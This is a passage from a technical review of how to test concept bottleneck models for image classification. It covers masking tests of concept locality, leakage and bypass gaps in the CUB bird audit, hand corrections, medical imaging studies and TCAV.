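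The team also ran tests on CUB and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using ten kinds of object, such as bowls and spoons, as the COCO concepts. For CUB, it covered each bird part with a black patch that stopped where another part was closer. For COCO, it used the supplied boxes. The table also includes three variants of the CBM. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept as a list of numbers, and a probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) represents each as a probability distribution. A label-free CBM uses large pretrained models instead of human concept labels.

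| Dataset | Model | Worst-case change | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Seven-layer CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Seven-layer CBM | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
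| COCO | Seven-layer CBM | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The 0.500 in the top row is a full pass, because it is the average change in score we would expect if the predictor had no source of information about the shape except the shape's own location. Suppose that "is square" scores $p$ when the shape is hidden. Hiding a square changes the score from 1 to $p$, a difference of $1-p$, and hiding a triangle changes it from 0 to $p$, a difference of $p$. When squares and triangles are equally common, the average difference is 0.5 whatever $p$ is.

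On CUB, hiding the part a concept describes changed its score hardly more than hiding a different part. For instance, covering the belly changed the scores for the back by 0.10. The results were similar when the team filled the patches with average colours. In another test, they covered larger and larger circles around the tail, up to a radius of 30% of the image's width, and confident predictions of tail colour and shape still changed little. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the tail is hidden in some training photographs. If a photograph is labelled with a tail colour but doesn't show the tail, the network can only learn to predict the colour from something else, such as the chest.

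The CUB values are also low in absolute terms, partly because most of the 112 concepts are absent from any one bird. The concepts fall into 28 groups, such as the possible colours of the wing. The scores of absent concepts start near zero and have little room to fall, so an assessor should report the masking results separately for concepts that are present. ProbCBM's irrelevant value of 0.007 should not count in its favour, because covering the correct part changed its scores by only 0.008.

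The team recommends training on more varied combinations of concepts, because the same-label change fell as it added combinations. With half the combinations, the change was 0.06 on shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. But leaving out combinations also meant leaving out training images, and the same-label change cannot show which region a predictor uses. The advice still makes sense, because training on a bird with a black head and a white tail penalises any predictor that infers tail colour from the head.

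### What it means when the measures disagree

The seven-layer CBM on shapes has the worst possible result on one measure and an excellent result on another, and both are correct. When a shape disappears, the scores for the other locations barely change, so on ordinary drawings the predictor uses the right location. But gradient descent can find a pattern of pixels elsewhere that reverses the score, and that pattern may not resemble anything in the images the network would process in use. Deep networks are well known to be vulnerable to such deliberate changes.

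A high worst-case change is therefore weak evidence that a score came from the wrong place in a particular X-ray. A low one would be strong evidence that scores come from the concept's own region, provided the search was thorough, because it would cover text markers, tubes and scanner noise that nobody had thought to test. Raman's team tried to make the measure more realistic by penalising large alterations, but even with heavy penalties they found slightly altered drawings with a high change.

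On shapes, CEM and ProbCBM have a lower worst-case change than the ordinary CBM, but hiding an unrelated shape changes their scores almost as much as hiding the correct one. Raman and colleagues recommend models of this kind partly because of the lower worst-case change. The masking result favours the ordinary CBM and is more relevant to someone who has to interpret concept scores on ordinary images.

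Masking has the same limitations as other occlusion tests. An unfamiliar black patch can raise both values, and redundant cues can lower them. The most informative images are real ones in which the usual correlation does not hold, such as a black-headed bird with a white tail or a pneumothorax without a drain.

### Correlation or a wide receptive field?

Even if a model makes a concept score only from the features over the tail, those features may contain information about the head. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this in large pretrained vision transformers. They trained simple predictors on the features of one part at a time and computed the part specificity:

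$$\text{PS} = \text{accuracy from the correct part} - \text{accuracy from the other parts}$$

The accuracy measure is mean average precision, which is high when images with the attribute rank above those without it. Part specificity may be low because head and tail colours really are correlated, or because the network mixed information from the two parts. To distinguish these causes, the team compared late masking, which selects a part's features after the network has processed the whole image, with early masking, which keeps the parts separate throughout processing. Early masking prevents mixing, so any remaining ability to predict tail colour from the head must come from a real correlation.

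In an invented example, late masking gives 0.70 from the tail and 0.66 from the head, while early masking gives 0.68 and 0.45. The specificity is 0.04 with late masking and 0.23 with early masking. The head alone gives 0.45, and the other 0.21 of its late-masking score came from information that the network had carried over from the rest of the bird. In the team's experiment with the transformer DINOv3, late masking made the wrong part almost as good as the right one for predicting attributes of the head and wings. A concept model can therefore highlight exactly the right part and still use information from elsewhere.

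### Predicting a concept without using its region

Raman and colleagues also give a theorem about how accurate a predictor can be if it never uses the concept's own region. Suppose it knows some other concepts perfectly and has $s$ clues based on them. Each clue is present in at least a share $\beta$ of images and, when present, gives the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The theorem states that some predictor based only on the other concepts has an error of at most

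$$\epsilon \leq \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $s = 5$, this gives 0.05 + 0.5⁵ ≈ 8.1%. The predictor constructed in the proof goes through the five clues in order, answers according to the first one present, and guesses if there is none. It guesses on at most 0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1% of images, and on the others it is wrong at most 5% of the time.

The proof assumes more than the theorem states. It multiplies the probabilities that earlier clues are absent, which is valid only if the clues are independent. If all five are copies of one clue, they are absent together in half of all images. If the concept is a coin toss in those images, the error is

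$$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.275$$

No predictor based on those clues can do better, so the stated bound of 8.1% fails.

Independence between the clues does not guarantee the bound either, because the proof also applies each clue's overall reliability to images where the earlier clues are absent, and its reliability may be lower there. For example, there could be five independent clues, each present in half of the images, with a tail that is always black when at least two clues are present and black with probability 1/2 otherwise. When any given clue is present, the other four are all absent 1/16 of the time, so the clue is wrong in only 1/32 of cases, or 3.1%. This satisfies the theorem's conditions. But at most one clue is present in 6/32 of images, and any prediction from the clues is wrong for half of those, so the lowest possible error is 9.4%. The bound holds if the clues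 are independent and each stays at least 95% reliable when the earlier ones are absent.

In medicine, clues often share a cause, such as the severity of a disease, so an assessor should not quote the 8% as a guarantee. But even without the theorem, a predictor can be accurate while using the wrong region. If head and tail colour match in 95% of birds, a predictor that infers tail colour from the head alone is wrong 5% of the time. High concept accuracy is therefore no evidence of locality, although neither calculation shows that training would produce such a predictor.

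### The concept trustworthiness score

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, scored concepts by where their maps fall. For each image that contains concept $c$, they make a map for the concept's score and centre a box $B_c(x)$ of 90 × 90 pixels on its brightest point. The score is the share of images in which the box contains the concept's reference region $R_c(x)$, averaged over $C$ concepts:

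$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x \in I_c}\mathbf{1}[R_c(x) \subseteq B_c(x)]$$

Here $I_c$ is the set of images that contain the concept. CUB marks each part with a point, so this is in effect the pointing game with a margin of 45 pixels. The team cropped every photograph to the bird and scaled the crops to one size, because parts of a small bird would otherwise be too close together to tell apart.

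Ordinary CBMs scored between 11.7% and 26.2% on eight networks, and the team concluded that most of these models' concepts were untrustworthy. In one example, the map for "grey forehead" highlighted a bird's underparts. Removing the head from the photograph lowered the concept's probability only from 86.4% to 82.7%. This removal test is more direct evidence than the map, but it covers a single image.

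The team made the maps for the ordinary CBMs with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, so the low scores could partly reflect unfaithful maps. Grad-CAM++ may have lowered scores most for the three transformers, which scored 11.7% to 13.7%, against 18.9% to 26.2% for the five convolutional networks. Grad-CAM also did poorly on transformers in the chest X-ray studies described earlier. A random baseline would also help. If the crops were 224 pixels wide, a common size for these networks, a 90-pixel box would cover 16% of the image, so the transformers' maps may have been no better placed than random boxes.

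Huang's team blames the ordinary CBM's practice of averaging its last feature maps over the whole image before predicting concepts, which mixes the parts together. They replace the average with 2,000 learned prototypes. The model compares each prototype with every cell, keeps the best match, and predicts concepts from these matches. Three additions to the training encourage deep features to line up with the image, features to move with the image when it is flipped or rotated, and concepts about the same part to point to the same place. With ResNet-34, the score rose from 21.1% for the ordinary CBM to 43.2% with prototypes alone and 70.5% with the training additions as well. Accuracy on bird species rose from 79.1% to 81.1%.

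Part of this gain may come from how it was measured. The team scored the new model on its own prototype maps but the ordinary CBM on Grad-CAM++ maps, and one of the three additions directly trains the positions of the new model's maps. The team also ran an occlusion test, in which blacking out the relevant part reduced concept accuracy much more with the three additions than without them. This result supports the additions, but the test did not include an ordinary CBM.

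### Tests on medical images

Medical datasets usually have an outline of the lesion but no separate region for each concept. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Tonmoy, Che and colleagues, 2026) derives two regions from each outline. Concepts about shape, margin and brightness belong to the lesion itself. Shadowing and enhancement appear in the tissue beneath the lesion, so their region is a band there, about as tall as the lesion. A test that used the lesion outline for all 16 concepts would have penalised a correct shadowing score.

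The ordinary CBM predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 0.741, but only 14.9% of the value of its lesion-concept maps lay in the lesion region, and 21.1% of those maps peaked there. For the band below, the figures were 9.9% and 9.1%. Without a uniform-map baseline, 14.9% could mean very little localisation. Training a version to keep its maps inside the regions raised the lesion figures to 81.5% and 91.5%. These percentages measure only where the maps are active.

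Hiding the lesion tests more directly whether a concept score depends on it. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this with Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of photographs of skin disease. They blacked out a box around the lesion and measured how much of each concept score remained. They also checked whether the bright area of a Grad-CAM map included a point marked on the lesion. They compared their own model, LCBM, with VLG-CBM, an earlier model trained with boxes from an object detector.

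| Model | Maps that include the lesion point | Concept score left after hiding the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| VLG-CBM | 64.8% | 88.7% |
| LCBM | 84.6% | 65.8% |

The label-free CBM has the best result on the maps, level with LCBM or slightly above it, but it keeps four-fifths of its concept scores when a black patch covers the lesion. Even LCBM keeps about two-thirds. Some of what remains may be a default score that the model gives to any skin. The test also has no comparison in which healthy skin is blacked out, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from hiding the lesion and how much from the patch itself. The boxes mark lesions, not individual concepts, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, decided which concepts were present.

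*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) shows how to build such a control, though it tests models that combine images with text, not CBMs. On 452 X-rays, the researchers blacked out the box that radiologists had drawn around a finding. For comparison, they blacked out a rectangle of the same size, either at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest or, in a separate run, in a distant corner. The mirrored patch hides similar anatomy, so it is the fairer comparison for a finding in one lung, but it would be a poor control for a disease that affects both.

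Other recent evidence is weaker. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, show example maps for skin lesions and chest X-rays. The maps from ordinary CBMs were broad, and on X-rays the maps for different concepts overlapped. The paper reports no localisation score, and the overlap may partly come from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports as a limitation that its concepts for magnified skin images fell mostly on the lesion's border and the surrounding skin. The border is the right place for "irregular border" but not for a pattern inside the lesion, so results should be reported separately for each concept.

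### When context is legitimate evidence

Clinicians use context too. A radiologist who knows that a patient has just had a lung biopsy will take a faint line at the edge of the lung more seriously. If the surroundings make a concept more likely, strict locality discards that information and could make the predictor's scores less accurate.

Suppose a faint line is three times as common in X-rays with a real pleural line as in those without one. If the context puts one patient's chance of a pleural line at 10%, seeing the faint line raises it to 25%. For another patient, whose context puts the chance at 60%, the same faint line raises it to 82%. Both probabilities are correct, but a reader would be mistaken to take 82% to mean that the line is clearly visible, because identical pixels gave 25% for the first patient.

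Raman and colleagues reply that a concept score based on correlations can be accurate but no longer explains the prediction. In the earlier pneumothorax CBM, concept scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gave a pneumothorax score of 0.86. If both concept scores come from the chest drain, the radiologist sees two pieces of evidence where there is only one. In a patient with the same collapse but no drain, both concept scores might fall to 0.1, giving a logit of 0.3 + 0.2 − 2.5 = −2.0 and a pneumothorax score of 0.12. A CBM can use context more openly by giving it a concept of its own, such as "chest drain present". The radiologist can then see how much the drain contributes, and the developer can remove that concept.

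The objection does hold for regions that are too small. In ultrasound, a lesion is "hypoechoic" if it looks darker than the fat around it, so the region for that concept has to include some of that fat. A predictor may also use other areas to correct for haze, as in the earlier example. A small irrelevant masking value is therefore acceptable. If the value is large, an assessor should check which areas produce it before failing the model.

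Where the region's boundary is unclear, the assessor can cover the region and ask radiologists whether they would still report the concept. If they can't tell but the score stays at 0.9, the screen should not present the concept as visible in the image.

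## A full audit of concept models on bird photographs

Locality tests show whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image, but not where a concept model's class accuracy comes from. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, which Saralajew, Poeta and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses both questions. It examines an ordinary CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM), one of the variants that Raman's team tested. Both kinds of model typically classify more than 70% of CUB's photographs correctly by species. The audit checks the labels before testing the models.

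### What the labels can support

CUB has two sets of concept labels. For the original set, one online worker per photograph marked which of 312 attributes were present and gave a certainty from 1 to 4. Most concept models train on a processed set of 112 concepts, in which a majority vote decides each concept for the whole species. If most photographs of a species show a yellow wing, "yellow wing" counts as present in every photograph of that species, even where the wing is out of view or the bird is a female with brown wings.

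Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets of labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels with the highest certainty, about 55% of the pairs, raises agreement to just 84%, so hesitant workers are not the main cause of the disagreement. In almost two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the species label marks as absent. Agreement of 82% is weaker than it sounds, because if each bird had one concept from each of the 28 groups, answering "absent" every time would be right 75% of the time.

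A predictor that reported exactly what the workers saw would have a concept accuracy of about 82% against the species labels. The audited CBM and CEM score about 95% against those labels and about 81% against the per-image labels. To reach 95% on the species labels, a model has to predict what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible in the image. A model could even score 100% by recognising the species and looking up its concepts, without checking whether any of them are visible.

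The team also measured how well the true concepts identify the species. They trained three types of classifier on only the per-image concept labels, without the photographs. The best one named the correct species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The species-level concept labels are useless for this measurement because each species has a unique list, which a classifier could memorise.

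A sound model could exceed 37.5%, because the workers made mistakes and a plain "yes" for "red wing" discards the shade of red, which a network can legitimately use. But a gap of more than 30 points between the concepts and the published models needs an explanation.

### Leakage and the bypass gap

One possible explanation is leakage, meaning that concept scores carry class information beyond what the named concepts express. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives a simple example in which a model must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4". The true concept labels determine the answer for 3s and 4s but don't help with the other eight digits, half of which are odd. If all digits are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. But a network's concept scores are decimals, so if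 5s tend to score 0.10 for "is a 3" and 6s tend to score 0.02, the label predictor can distinguish them and exceed 60%, even though a reader can't interpret either score.

Class information can also bypass the concept scores. This can happen in a CEM because it predicts the class from its internal list of numbers for each concept, while the user sees only the scores.

To measure both effects, the team used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to name the species from a fixed set of numbers. One probe received the concept scores and another received the scores rounded to yes or no. The two gaps are

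$$\text{bypass gap} = \text{model's own accuracy} - \text{accuracy from scores}$$

$$\text{encoding gap} = \text{accuracy from scores} - \text{accuracy from rounded scores}$$

| Concept labels in training | Model | Own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores | Bypass gap | Encoding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Species | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 | 0.1 |
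| Per-image | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Per-image | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 15.3 | 13.5 |

In the last row, the CEM's rounded scores support 38.8% accuracy, about as much as the true concepts do. The decimals add 13.5 points, and information that the user never sees adds another 15.3.

A small encoding gap does not rule out leakage. With species labels, both gaps in this column are below one point, yet the rounded scores still support almost 70% accuracy. Each species has its own pattern of yes and no, so the rounded scores can identify the species. Rounding, which some researchers use to prevent leakage, removes almost none of the class information here.

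The bypass gap has a margin of error too. A CBM's label predictor receives only the concept scores, so its true bypass gap should be zero. The measured gap of 3.6 points probably arises because the label predictor was trained with the rest of the network, while the probe was fitted afterwards. An assessor should therefore not treat a gap of a few points as strong evidence of a bypass. The CEM's gap of 15.3 points is more convincing, particularly because a third probe, trained on the CEM's internal lists, recovered the missing information and reached 68.6%.

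Other researchers measure leakage concept by concept, as the information a predicted concept carries about the class minus the information its true label carries:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $\hat{C}_i$ is the predicted concept, $C_i$ its true label, $Y$ the class and $I$ the mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are unrelated. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Skirzynski, Cheon and colleagues report an average leakage of 0.052 for a CBM and 0.098 for a CEM, from one training run each. A third model scored 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so low leakage can mean that the concepts play no part in the prediction.

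*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that is easy to explain to a developer. The test keeps only the concepts known to be irrelevant to the class and measures how much accuracy remains. If "young" helps a model guess which team a basketball player belongs to, the score for "young" contains information about something other than age.

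### Correcting a concept by hand

A CBM is supposed to let a user overwrite a wrong concept score and get a better prediction. Leakage undermines this because the label predictor learned from the model's own scores, which carry information beyond the named concept.

Suppose two species both have black tails, but the network scores "black tail" mostly from the head, typically giving the first species 0.6 and the second 0.9. The label predictor learns that a score below 0.75 indicates the first species. A user sees that a bird of the first species has a plainly black tail and raises the score to 1. The correction is accurate, but it switches the prediction to the wrong species.

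Saralajew's team did not test corrections, but Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, did. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

where $R_S$ is the model's average loss after a user sets those concepts to their true values, and $R_\varnothing$ is its average loss before any correction. Nobody is likely to check 112 concepts for every image, so what matters most in practice is the harm from correcting a few. The team found that harm tended to be greater when the concept list left out more of what determines the class. Training a model to do well once every concept is correct reduced the harm at that endpoint, but did not reliably prevent it along the way. They therefore added a training penalty for any correction that increases the loss.

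In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts. As intended, the penalty again reduced the share of correction sequences with any harm, this time by about 40 percentage points. But in all 80 sets, the model trained with the penalty had a higher loss before, during and after correction than the model trained without it. A model can reduce its measured harm by starting from a worse prediction or by responding less to every correction, and a model that did not respond to corrections at all would have zero harm. An assessor should therefore ask for the loss before and after correction as well as the harm.

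### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list cannot be accurate. On CUB with only 22 concepts, a CBM designed not to leak had a species accuracy of 47.6%. A hybrid model, which also passes 500 unlabelled numbers to the label predictor, reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well.

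The hybrid also seemed to use the named concepts in much the same way as the model without leakage. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of the model without leakage. The hybrid's accuracy also improved when users corrected concepts. Both results depended on training the hybrid to perform well with every concept corrected. Without this training, only 2.0 of the five inputs matched.

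The paper calls leakage benign under two conditions. The extra numbers must hold the class information that the concepts lack, and the information about each named concept must stay in the part of the model that a correction overwrites. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, have since proved that these conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. They construct cases in which the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes, yet a correction does arbitrarily large harm. The proof does not show how often such cases occur.

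Saralajew's team accepts that some leakage can be harmless, but wants developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. This is a sensible rule where errors can cause serious harm. Developers cannot tell from the hybrid's accuracy or weights what its 500 unlabelled numbers represent, and in a pneumothorax model such numbers could represent the chest drain.

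### Shrinking the receptive field

To find out how class information gets into concept scores, Saralajew's team built concept models that differed mainly in their receptive field. Each model scores every concept at every position in the image and keeps the highest value. The team trained the models to predict the species-level concept labels, but not to predict the species, and then used a probe to measure how much class information the scores contained.

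The small receptive fields came from BagNet, a convolutional network by Brendel and Bethge. Most of its layers use filters one cell wide, which don't enlarge the receptive field. BagNet can therefore have many layers while each final cell depends only on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The images were cropped around the bird and were 224 pixels wide.

| Network | Patch as a share of the image | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
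|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of it | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.6% | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 0.2% | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the class information in ResNet-50's scores disappears when each score has to come from a small patch, which suggests that the information came from the wider image, such as the combination of head, body and background. Concept accuracy also falls, because a wing's shape or a pattern of several colours doesn't fit in a patch 9 pixels wide. Some of the lost class information was therefore legitimate, and the experiment can't separate it from the rest. The team acknowledges that switching from ResNet-50 to BagNet may change more than the receptive field.

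The team points out that BagNet-33's 43% is close to the 37.5% that the true concepts support. The two figures are less comparable than they seem, because the 43% comes from a model trained on species labels and the 37.5% from per-image labels. With per-image labels, BagNet-33 reached only 25%.

Another question for a developer is whether the concept predictor was trained to predict both the concepts and the class. When the team trained BagNet-33 this way, the accuracy of species predictions from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

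The other question is whether many concepts tend to score high together. A CBM usually calculates a concept score from

$$s_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $g$ is the image's feature vector, $w_i$ is the concept's weight vector and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. Only the angle measures how well the image matches the concept. In an ordinary CBM, the lengths of the two vectors accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores, and images with longer feature vectors tended to have more concepts near the maximum. A user who sees five high scores may think the model has made five observations, when the image has simply produced one strong response.

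### Where each score peaks

BagNet-33's concept accuracy is 90.4%, still above the 82% that a predictor would get by reporting what the workers saw. So even with small patches, the model predicts concepts that are typical of the species but not visible. Identifying the patches it uses helps explain how.

Each BagNet-33 score comes from the single highest-scoring patch, so its exact source is known without a saliency map. The team counted a hit if the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the point that marks the concept's body part in CUB. (This distance follows the formula in the paper's appendix; the main text describes a slightly different scaling.) They included only cases where the concept was present, the part was visible and the model had predicted the concept correctly.

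| Part the concept describes | Hit rate, species labels | Hit rate, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, the model usually predicts the colour of the belly or the wing from a patch on the head. This happens because anything that identifies the species also predicts all of its concept labels, and the head is the most distinctive part of many birds and is usually in view. Training favours using the head because a network that recognises it can give the correct label for "white belly" even when the belly is hidden, where a network that relied on the belly would fail.

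Per-image labels weaken this reward because they vary between photographs of the same species. The head doesn't show whether the worker saw a white belly in a given photograph. With these labels, the hit rate for body concepts rises to 0.46, but the rate for head concepts falls to 0.59.

Even with per-image labels, the model scores no better on tails and legs than a random point would. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a random point would score roughly 0.07, or somewhat less for parts near the edge. Parts of the head are easier to hit because CUB marks the bill, eyes, crown, forehead, nape and throat separately, and these points lie close together. A patch anywhere on a small head can count as a hit for most of them.

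The experiment shows that a small receptive field lets an assessor see which patch a score came from, but doesn't make the network use the right patch. An assessor should therefore ask how a model's concept labels were made before relying on its design to ensure locality.

### Hiding the part

The test of peak locations works only for models that score each position separately, so the team also used an occlusion test, which works for any concept model, to compare BagNet-33 with the CEM. Both models were trained on species labels. The team blurred the part that each concept describes and, as controls, an unrelated part or a random area. The table gives the average fall in the concept's score. The control values were calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

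| Model | Range of scores | Correct part blurred | Unrelated part blurred | Random area blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 |
| CEM | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

The scores have different ranges, so they are best compared within each row. Blurring the correct part lowers BagNet-33's scores five times as much as blurring a random area. Blurring an unrelated part is a tougher control, and it causes almost two-thirds of the drop seen with the correct part. The average also combines two different results. Blurring the head lowers the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowers the scores of their own concepts by only 0.135. This fits the finding that models often use the head to score concepts about the rest of the bird.

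The CEM's concept scores hardly change whichever area is blurred, yet blurring the correct part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user who compared the scores before and after would see almost no difference and have no explanation for the new prediction. This is expected given the bypass gap, since the CEM predicts the species from information that its scores do not show.

The paper gives the rate of changed predictions only for blurring the correct part, so some of the 19.4% may be a reaction to blur in general. Measuring the same rate when other parts are blurred would test this. When a concept's score is near 1, its logit can also change substantially while the score barely moves. If the logit falls from 6 to 4, for example, the score falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. Comparing logits would show whether the CEM's concepts are insensitive or just close to their maximum.

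### Carrying the audit over to medical images

The label check applies directly to medical images, though the risk differs. Medical concept labels often describe the individual image. For the breast-ultrasound collection BUS-BRA, Lai and colleagues had two specialists label each image without knowing the diagnosis, and a senior reader settled disagreements. This avoids the main fault of CUB's species labels, but a developer can reintroduce it by deriving concepts from the diagnosis or copying one patient's labels to all of that patient's images.

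It can also return if the same people judge the concepts and the disease. In *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026) used CT scans on which radiologists had rated both the features of each nodule and how likely it was to be cancer. A radiologist who suspects cancer may be more likely to call a margin irregular, and then even the "true" concept labels contain some information about the diagnosis. The review *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* recommends annotating concepts independently for a similar reason.

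An assessor should also calculate how well the true concepts predict the diagnosis, but leakage may be harder to spot this way than with bird species. Telling 200 species apart takes $\log_2 200 = 7.6$ bits, whereas telling benign from malignant takes at most one. A few true concepts might be enough for the diagnosis, which would leave little room for a gap between their accuracy and the model's. In the breast-ultrasound study by Tonmoy and colleagues, a CBM with 16 concepts had an AUC of 0.869 for the diagnosis, against 0.874 for a network without a bottleneck. Either the 16 concepts cover nearly everything that matters, or their scores leak. The AUC of a classifier trained on the true concept labels alone would help to tell which. One reason to suspect leakage is that only about a fifth of that CBM's maps for lesion concepts peaked in the lesion region.

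Researchers can measure the bypass gap for any model that shows concept scores. Measuring it is especially important for hybrids such as the lung-nodule model by Ali and colleagues, which deliberately passes other image features to the classifier alongside its eight concepts. The team warns that the concepts do not fully explain each decision. The model's AUC fell from 0.94 on its original data to 0.79 on data from elsewhere. Measuring the gap on both datasets would show whether the other image features were more useful on one than on the other.

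Removing concepts to see whether diagnosis gets worse is a simpler test, but it can't replace these measurements. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reports that performance fell as the researchers set more of the high concept scores to zero. This shows that the classifier uses the scores, but not that they mean what their names suggest, because removing a leaky score would also hurt performance.

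The receptive-field experiment transfers least well. A small patch may be enough for a speck of calcium, but not for the shape of a lesion or the width of a heart. Occlusion is easier to transfer because it works with lesion outlines or boxes, provided there is a control. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* uses a score equal to the share of correct "yes" answers that change when the marked box is hidden, minus the share that change when a same-sized patch elsewhere is hidden. If the shares are 40% and 25%, the score is 15 points.

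Medical evidence on correcting concepts by hand is still thin. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) shows corrections that repaired wrong predictions on ovarian ultrasound and chest X-rays, but only as case studies. Lai and colleagues ran a larger test on three breast-ultrasound collections, using CEMs with six groups of concepts. They separated the average harm $H$ of corrections that increased the loss from the average gain $G$ of those that reduced it:

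$$\text{loss after} = \text{loss before} + H - G$$

They compared two ways of training a model to accept corrections, one that minimises its average loss over the possible corrections and one that minimises its worst loss. To isolate the effect of the corrections, they started both models from the same uncorrected prediction. Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, but it always reduced gain by more. When the models were trained and tested on BUS-BRA, harm fell by 0.039 and gain by 0.073, so the loss after correction was 0.034 higher. The 21 comparisons share data and models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate studies. On a reserved set of 146 patients, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

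The models also predicted the concepts poorly. For each of the six groups in BUS-BRA, they were less accurate than always guessing the most common value. A radiologist using such a model would have to correct concepts constantly. Corrections might help in a different way if the concept predictions were better.

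## Checking concepts extracted from an already trained network

Hospitals often have to assess a classifier that somebody else trained without a concept layer. An analyst can still search its internal features for concepts, and might report that the network called an X-ray a pneumothorax because of a visible pleural line. That report makes three claims:

1. The features contain enough information to tell whether a pleural line is visible.
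2. The classifier's output depends on that information.
3. The name is right, so the information concerns the pleural line and not something that tends to appear with it.

It is easy to mistake evidence for the first claim for evidence of all three.

### Fitting a concept vector and computing a TCAV score

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, dates from 2018 and works as follows:

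1. Collect images that show the concept, such as 50 X-rays with a visible pleural line, and a comparison set of other images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the features $a$ at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of features. The CAV, $v$, is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept images.
4. For each image $x$ of class $t$, compute how much the logit $y^t$ would rise for a small step along $v$:

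$$S(x) = \nabla_a\, y^t(x) \cdot v$$

5. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's images $X_t$ for which this value is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_t : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_t|}$$

Some methods replace the linear classifier in step 3 with a subtraction. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average features of the comparison examples from those of the concept examples, because earlier work found this more robust.

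The first claim holds if $v$ separates new images that contain the concept from new images that don't. The TCAV score tests the second claim, but it depends only on the sign of $S(x)$ for each image. A concept that raises the logit by a negligible amount in every image has a score of 1, so an analyst should also report the average size of $S(x)$.

### A concept that the network encodes but does not use

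Suppose a layer has two features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the network computes

$$\text{logit} = 3 \times \text{drain} - 1$$

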